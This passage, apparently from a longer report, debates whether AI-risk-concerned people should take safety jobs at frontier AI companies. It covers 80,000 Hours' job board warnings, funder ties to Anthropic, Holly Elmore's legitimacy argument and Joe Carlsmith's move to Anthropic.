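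Job titles are weak evidence of whether a role makes AI safer. OpenAI's openings on the *Opportunities Board* have included a product manager for cyber safety, who might work on preventing attacks or on making the product easier to sell to worried customers.

### Who needs the advertisement?

Elizabeth, another commenter under Raemon's post, was willing to assume that some people could do good safety work at OpenAI, but doubted that they would need 80,000 Hours to tell them about the job. OpenAI was the most publicised AI company in the world, Elizabeth argued, so anyone who discovered its jobs only through the board was probably a poor candidate. Elizabeth thought the listing was more likely to sway someone who already knew about OpenAI and was hesitating, because it associated the job with 80,000 Hours' good reputation. Elizabeth made an exception for security specialists, who might not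 think of applying to an AI company.

Nobody in the discussion could describe such a person. Jeff Kaufman, who defended listing good roles at harmful organisations, said he wasn't convinced that the OpenAI safety listings would change anyone's plans for the better. He didn't object to dropping them for that reason, though he also thought they did little harm. The listings might still help people who know about OpenAI but not that a particular team is hiring, though somebody with the contacts and experience Raemon had in mind would probably hear about the vacancy anyway.

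JackM made the replaceability argument here too, preferring a safety-minded hire to an indifferent one. This supports advertising the jobs only if the listing changes who gets hired and if caring about safety makes a difference after they join. Raemon expected a typical recruit to do slight harm, because OpenAI is good at moving competent people into capabilities work. A security engineer or a researcher on a well-defined safety project is less likely than a generalist to be moved, so the replaceability argument is stronger for the narrow list Barnes described than for the one Remmelt had complained about.

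### What readers take from a listing

In its guide to the board, 80,000 Hours tells visitors that "we endorse the role, not the organisation". Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, thought many visitors would miss the distinction, partly because 80,000 Hours does more or less endorse many of the other employers it lists. He proposed splitting the board into one section for jobs at organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and another for any job that might do a lot of good. He also said he would think better of the existing design if a survey found that fewer than 10% of visitors saw a listing as a kind of endorsement of the employer. Such a survey would be cheap and could have settled much of what the commenters spent days arguing about.

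A commenter called Rebecca argued that endorsing a role already means judging the company. To recommend a job to a stranger, 80,000 Hours has to believe that the company is run well enough for a newcomer to do it, and OpenAI had not met that standard with the superalignment team. This is the best objection to Barnes's distinction, but it applies much less to security jobs, because the company wants that work done for its own reasons.

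Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wanted 80,000 Hours to write blunter warnings, not remove good jobs just because careless readers might misunderstand. He compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which fails at its main task if it can't give a bad rating. He also recalled the harm done when people trusted the movement's good opinion of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX. Habryka's draft warning compared a job at OpenAI to working for a large tobacco company in the hope of making its products less harmful. Cotton-Barratt kept the comparison in his own version but made it more tentative, and added that thoughtful people disagree about whether to slow AI down.

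80,000 Hours changed its note on OpenAI two days after Raemon's post, and its warnings have become much stronger since.

| Date | Company | What 80,000 Hours told applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Early July 2024 | OpenAI | A "leading" company, in the news over its safety work |
| 5 July 2024 | OpenAI | We recommend specific positions, and not necessarily others |
| 8 August 2024 | OpenAI | Read about "concerns about doing harm", and about its HR practices |
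| March 2026 | OpenAI | We do not recommend "almost any roles" |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Take a safety role only with a confident case for its impact |

In the August 2024 revision, 80,000 Hours also replaced "recommended" with "posted" when describing its listing of specific OpenAI jobs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind welcomed the new note but wanted the HR warning to link to a different news article. The linked article was about clauses that stopped staff from talking to regulators, but Nanda would sooner warn a friend about the threat to cancel departing employees' equity.

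80,000 Hours still gives mixed messages about what a listing means. Its guide describes one as "a positive signal" that a job may be worth considering. In August 2026 the front page, 80,000 Hours' *Jobs*, still had the "handpicked" line that Remmelt had objected to three years earlier. Staff normally spend less than a minute on each role at organisations they know. That may be enough if somebody has already studied the team, but a check that short is unlikely to catch a product job with a safety title.

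### The funder's tie to Anthropic

If 80,000 Hours works like a rating agency, readers need to know about its connections to the companies it rates. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in January 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. 80,000 Hours discloses the marriage and Amodei's equity in Anthropic and OpenAI in a footnote to its career review, attached to a link to one of Karnofsky's articles. It does not repeat the disclosure on the job board's Anthropic page.

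The tie attracted more attention when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objected that the IPO had turned employees sympathetic to effective altruism into multimillionaires and billionaires. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies.

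None of this shows that the funder influenced the listings. Amodei's stake in OpenAI did not spare that company from harsh warnings, and the current note on Anthropic is hard to explain as an attempt to protect its reputation. By Remmelt's count, 80,000 Hours still listed 33 Anthropic jobs in July 2024, after it had cut back on OpenAI listings, but the scandals at OpenAI are enough to explain the difference. Still, adding a one-line disclosure beside the Anthropic vacancies would take almost no effort.

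### The board in late 2026

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours focused the board further on AI. The board's manager explained in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that rapid progress had made work on transformative AI look far more valuable than work on global health, animal welfare or climate change. The board therefore stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in those fields but kept junior ones, mainly for the career capital. Roughly 88% of users over the previous year had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, so the change probably affected few of them.

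80,000 Hours wrote that it had "stopped recommending" the jobs it removed, and it was prepared to lose some of its audience as a result. If taking down a senior global health job withdraws a recommendation, then leaving up an Anthropic job recommends at least that role. Barnes has said that the layout and guide let the board include jobs that are mainly good for career capital "without too much risk of misunderstanding". The click figures can't confirm that, because they show which jobs people wanted to see, not what people thought a listing meant.

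In November 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in advanced AI systems, had 11, and Redwood Research had 5. Big companies have more vacancies, so these numbers don't show favouritism, but a casual visitor still sees a lot of jobs at frontier companies. The label on those companies' listings covers policy as well as safety and security, so it is broader than the limit Barnes described for OpenAI in 2024.

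80,000 Hours now puts a severe warning beside its Anthropic jobs. *Anthropic* tells applicants that the frontier companies are speeding towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that "this is gambling with our future". It advises applicants to take a safety role at one of these companies only if they have a confident case that it will do more for safety than their other options, and have checked that case with other people. Raemon made a similar point about OpenAI in 2024, saying that its jobs might suit a few well-informed people with a plan, but thought this was a reason to keep them off a job board.

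## Do safety jobs lend legitimacy to the race? Holly Elmore, PauseAI and the replies

Critics of the job board worried that 80,000 Hours' reputation would lend credibility to the jobs it advertised. Holly Elmore has a similar worry about the people who take those jobs. She thinks a frontier company that hires someone known for caring about AI risk gains some of that person's reputation and can keep racing more easily.

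Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and spent years in effective altruism before breaking with it. She runs PauseAI US, a grassroots group that campaigns for a pause. It began with protests outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco and now focuses on getting voters to talk to their representatives.

PauseAI is an international body. In a post on its behalf, da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI US "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". PauseAI wants a pause on the most dangerous systems until their builders can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. It does not seem to have a prominent position on safety jobs at the companies, so it would be a mistake to assume it shares Elmore's.

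### The argument

Elmore's case has four premises:

1. The companies impose a risk on everyone that nobody should have to tolerate.
2. Respected safety staff make the companies look more responsible than they are.
3. That reputation helps the companies recruit, keeps up morale and makes a pause less likely.
4. The harm this does outweighs the good that comes from the safety research.

If all four are true, safety staff should leave.

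Many people on both sides accept the first premise. In a mid-2026 interview with Liron Shapira, a podcast host who belongs to PauseAI US, Elmore put the chance of disaster at 50 to 60% (Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*). She said the risk would be intolerable even below 50%. Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic, also puts the risk in double digits and thinks no private company should be able to impose it.

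Elmore has been making the rest of the argument since at least early 2024. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she recalled that safety teams at the companies had once seemed sensible, but she now thought the companies had "captured the people who cared about it". She concluded that people who are really concerned about AI safety don't work with these companies.

By 2026 Elmore had extended the charge to people outside the companies. She told Shapira that independent safety researchers "completely depend" on the companies for permission to study their models, and that people who train in technical safety go "almost entirely into industry". On this view, Benton only partly escaped the problem by moving from Anthropic to METR. Elmore wants outside regulators with real power over the companies. The dependence is a real problem, but she gave no figures for where trainees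 end up. She also overstated her case when she said the only good jobs 80,000 Hours would recommend were at OpenAI and Anthropic, since its job board lists several independent safety groups.

### Do safety staff make a company look responsible?

The evidence that safety staff raise trust in an AI company is indirect. No survey seems to show it, and no lawmaker seems to have said so on record. A pollster could test it fairly easily by telling half of a sample that a company employs well-known safety researchers, then comparing how much each half trusts the company.

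Elmore's main observation is that the closeness between safety people and the companies confuses the public. She asked The Inside View's listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives dating each other and going to the same parties. An outsider might conclude that the danger couldn't be very serious. This harm differs slightly from the one in the second premise, because the warnings could become less convincing even if the company gained no trust.

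Similarly, Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that several elected officials have noticed that the companies talk about risk without asking anyone to stop them. This account is second-hand, and the complaint is about what people at the companies don't say, so a safety researcher could respond by speaking more bluntly, without resigning.

Some of Elmore's own evidence counts against the idea that safety staff do much to reassure the public. She told Shapira that 60 to 80% of people support PauseAI US's positions, depending on the question, so any reassurance hasn't worked very well. Most voters have probably never heard of these researchers. Any effect is more likely to be on much smaller groups, such as possible recruits, journalists who cover AI, and officials who follow the field.

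Anthropic's reputation is disputed even among people who follow AI closely. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company went public, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called it "not a safe AI company". The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and the organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers presumably thought many people believed Anthropic was safe, which fits Elmore's premise. But the company's many respected safety researchers did not deter the signers. Someone could also sign the statement and still want careful people to work at Anthropic.

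### Recruitment, morale and the chance of a pause

Carlsmith's essay announcing his move to Anthropic gives the recruitment claim a little support. He named Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez as people whose safety work there seemed to him to do good, and he counted having more colleagues with a similar focus as a benefit. He also felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because of its attitude to safety. So respected safety staff probably do attract others like them.

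For the argument to work, though, they also have to attract people to capabilities or commercial jobs, and nobody has published recruitment data on that. Jacob Coxon might be an example, since he did capabilities work and had thought Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI. But he could have got that impression from Anthropic's founders or its published policies.

Elmore would like to make the jobs less attractive. She said in 2024 that AI company employees had a wonderful workplace and a huge salary, and that "everybody thinks you're a hero". Taking away the admiration might deter a few undecided people. But it might also deter the wrong people, because applicants who care what the AI safety community thinks of them would stay away, leaving the companies to hire from those who don't.

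Stigma can also alienate allies. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*, Elmore told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that they should be ashamed of their complicity, and that she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab. One person who objected had given PauseAI $30,000. Another commenter cited a survey in which only 5% of forum users wanted to accelerate AI. A third replied that Elmore was criticizing people who feared the technology but stayed friendly with the companies, which the survey did not measure.

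Elmore told Shapira that hiring Carlsmith had reassured Anthropic's employees that they were right to be there. This is plausible, but she presented it as her impression and cited no employee who had said so. She also suspects that when employees start to doubt the company's righteousness, Anthropic has to ease their doubts, for example by speaking favourably about a pause.

That fits poorly with her conclusion. If Anthropic makes concessions to keep worried employees happy, they have some influence, and the company would have less reason to make concessions if they all left. Elmore could answer that the concessions are only talk. Some may be, but the training pauses that summer, which came partly in response to a letter from employees, were not.

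The claim about avoiding a pause had a partial test in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, including one called Fable, for about three weeks. The government did this despite whatever reputation Anthropic's safety staff had given the company. Elmore was glad to see the government take charge but dismayed that many technical safety people sided with Anthropic. She took this as a sign that they had grown too fond of the company and its products to welcome a real restriction. They may also have had other reasons, since Shapira, who wants a pause, thought that Fable itself was probably doing more good than harm.

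### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith is a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In November 2025 he went to Anthropic to help design Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out how the model should think and behave. He thought his background suited the work unusually well and that he would learn how the ideas he had been writing about worked in practice, but he was not confident that going was the right decision.

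He raises most of the objections himself in his essay. One is that the worst danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He has some sympathy for this, but thinks an AI could also cause a catastrophe while following badly written instructions. Another is that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety community's talent. He calls this a real concern and admits that he is mostly just accepting it.

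He guesses that Anthropic does more good than harm overall. He thinks frontier companies are well placed to do useful things such as setting an example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He thinks this outweighs its contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks a safety job can be worth taking even at a company that does more harm than good.

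Carlsmith raises the legitimacy problem near the end of his list. He worried that taking the job would signal more approval of Anthropic than he felt, and he wrote the essay partly to correct that. In it he says that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that in a wiser world nobody would let any of these companies try. People who read the essay are unlikely to take it as an endorsement, but it is very long, and many people will have heard only that he had joined Anthropic.

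Elmore publicly responded "Sellout" and called the essay "grade A cope". In *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry” in FOOM Magazine*, she quotes the journalist Mordechai Rorvig, who had felt some understanding for Carlsmith but wondered, after her response, if he had been too forgiving.

Elmore expanded on this to Shapira, arguing that Carlsmith had set out every reason not to take the job and then behaved as though admitting them made it acceptable. She is right that disclosure doesn't undo harm. But Carlsmith also argued that the good would outweigh the harm, and she did not show where that argument fails. Instead she guessed that he had found the job too exciting to turn down. Shapira had objected earlier in the interview to her habit of psychoanalysing people in public. Even if her guess about Carlsmith is correct, people can do useful work for selfish reasons.

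Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, but he does not say in his essay how anyone would recognise it. He hopes he would admit it and leave if he came to see the job as a mistake. His one fairly concrete example of a strong reason to leave is finding that he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted to.

A commenter asked Carlsmith why someone helping to shape Claude would accept shares that could lose value if he recommended caution. Carlsmith replied that he took the conflict of interest seriously but planned to accept the equity for now. He said he wanted to be able to give some of it away, and that he also cared about his own freedom and security and about helping his family.

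Another commenter asked why Carlsmith had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Carlsmith said he wanted to think through the condition about public support and might still sign. That's reasonable, but his answer to the worry about endorsement depends on people knowing what he thinks, and far more people would notice a signature than read his essay.

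Anthropic gained a well-known name when it hired Carlsmith, but it gains almost no legitimacy from hiring an unknown engineer to protect model weights. The legitimacy argument therefore gives that engineer little reason to turn down the job.

### Is the research worth the cost?

Elmore thinks the research done in safety jobs is worth very little. She wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that the only meaningful technical safety work will come after a pause, with outside regulators in control. If so, even a small boost to a company's reputation makes a safety job net negative. Carlsmith thinks that learning how to make AI safe is much of what a pause would be for, and he doesn't want to put off that work and bet everything on getting a long enough pause.

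Other opponents of these jobs argue more modestly that one extra researcher barely improves the odds, because the companies put far more effort into capabilities and a newcomer has little influence over their direction. Even so, if a researcher raised humanity's chance of survival from 20% to 20.01%, that would save 800,000 lives in expectation, in a world of eight billion people. But the gain would roughly disappear if taking the job also reduced by 0.01 percentage points the chance of a pause that would have saved everyone. Nobody can measure effects this small, so people rely on their general view of the companies.

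Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, accepts more of the case for staying than Elmore does. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that there are "real reasons to continue", above all insiders' access to information and resources. He said he was not judging those who stay. But he thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of releasing the next model. He also wrote that he had once played down the risks of his own research so he could continue work he loved.

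Bengio was also recruiting. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and told his readers that it lacked time "and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Recruiting doesn't make him wrong, but his readers have to compare what they could achieve at LawZero with what they could achieve at Anthropic, and he did not make that comparison. He wants people who leave to do technical research elsewhere, while Elmore thinks such research can't do much until there is a pause.

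### Staying and speaking publicly

A safety researcher could also keep the job and say openly that all the companies, including their own, should be stopped. If the harm comes from making the race look respectable, speaking out would remove much of it while letting the researcher continue the work. Shapira suggested recruits make this a condition of joining. He said he would feel guilty working at Anthropic unless he could at least put a line on his profile saying he worked there "but somebody should stop us".

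Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that a ban is politically achievable and thinks that a few more researchers calling for one would hardly be noticed. If people did notice, senior managers might start to see safety staff as troublemakers and listen to them less about other things. He would rather make the case inside the company. Soares replied that working at a company would do more harm if it won't let its alignment researchers call the situation insane in interviews, because outsiders would then hear only the hopeful part of what they think.

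Applicants can check this before they accept a job, as Carlsmith did. He needs Anthropic's approval for public writing about his work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. Formal permission may not be enough, however. One former employee of OpenAI and Google DeepMind recalled being afraid to speak publicly even when there was nothing specific to fear.

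Employees who sign an open letter may not achieve much if company leaders sign it too. The signers of the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter did not call for a slowdown now. Such a letter could even make the companies look more responsible.

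Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger and Marks went further in September, publicly confirming some of what Coxon had said when resigning. The main reply to Elmore on legitimacy is that the same jobs that make a company look responsible also make its employees more believable when they say it isn't.

Insiders' warnings don't always have that effect. A commenter under Carlsmith's essay noted that many people think the companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. The commenter thought employees with shares might be more persuasive among colleagues, because they would be arguing against their own financial interest. People who have left can also draw on their inside knowledge, at least until it goes out of date, and Coxon's post reached far more people than Hubinger's reply. So the value of insiders' warnings is a better argument for having worked at a company than for staying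 there indefinitely.

Elmore now tells people they are deluded if they think they can influence an AI company's values from within. She was less categorical in early 2024, when she was planning a protest outside OpenAI and wanted to remind its employees that they could leave or "agitate from within". She still makes some use of insiders, and has told lab employees they can always contact her if they want to "spill dirt" or need help leaving.

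*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that employees pledge to stop work on making models more capable for a fixed number of months. The pledge would take effect only if enough people at every frontier company in the world signed it. Signers could take leave, or keep coming to work but refuse to do anything except safety projects. The first step would be to survey employees to find out whether they would sign any version of the pledge.
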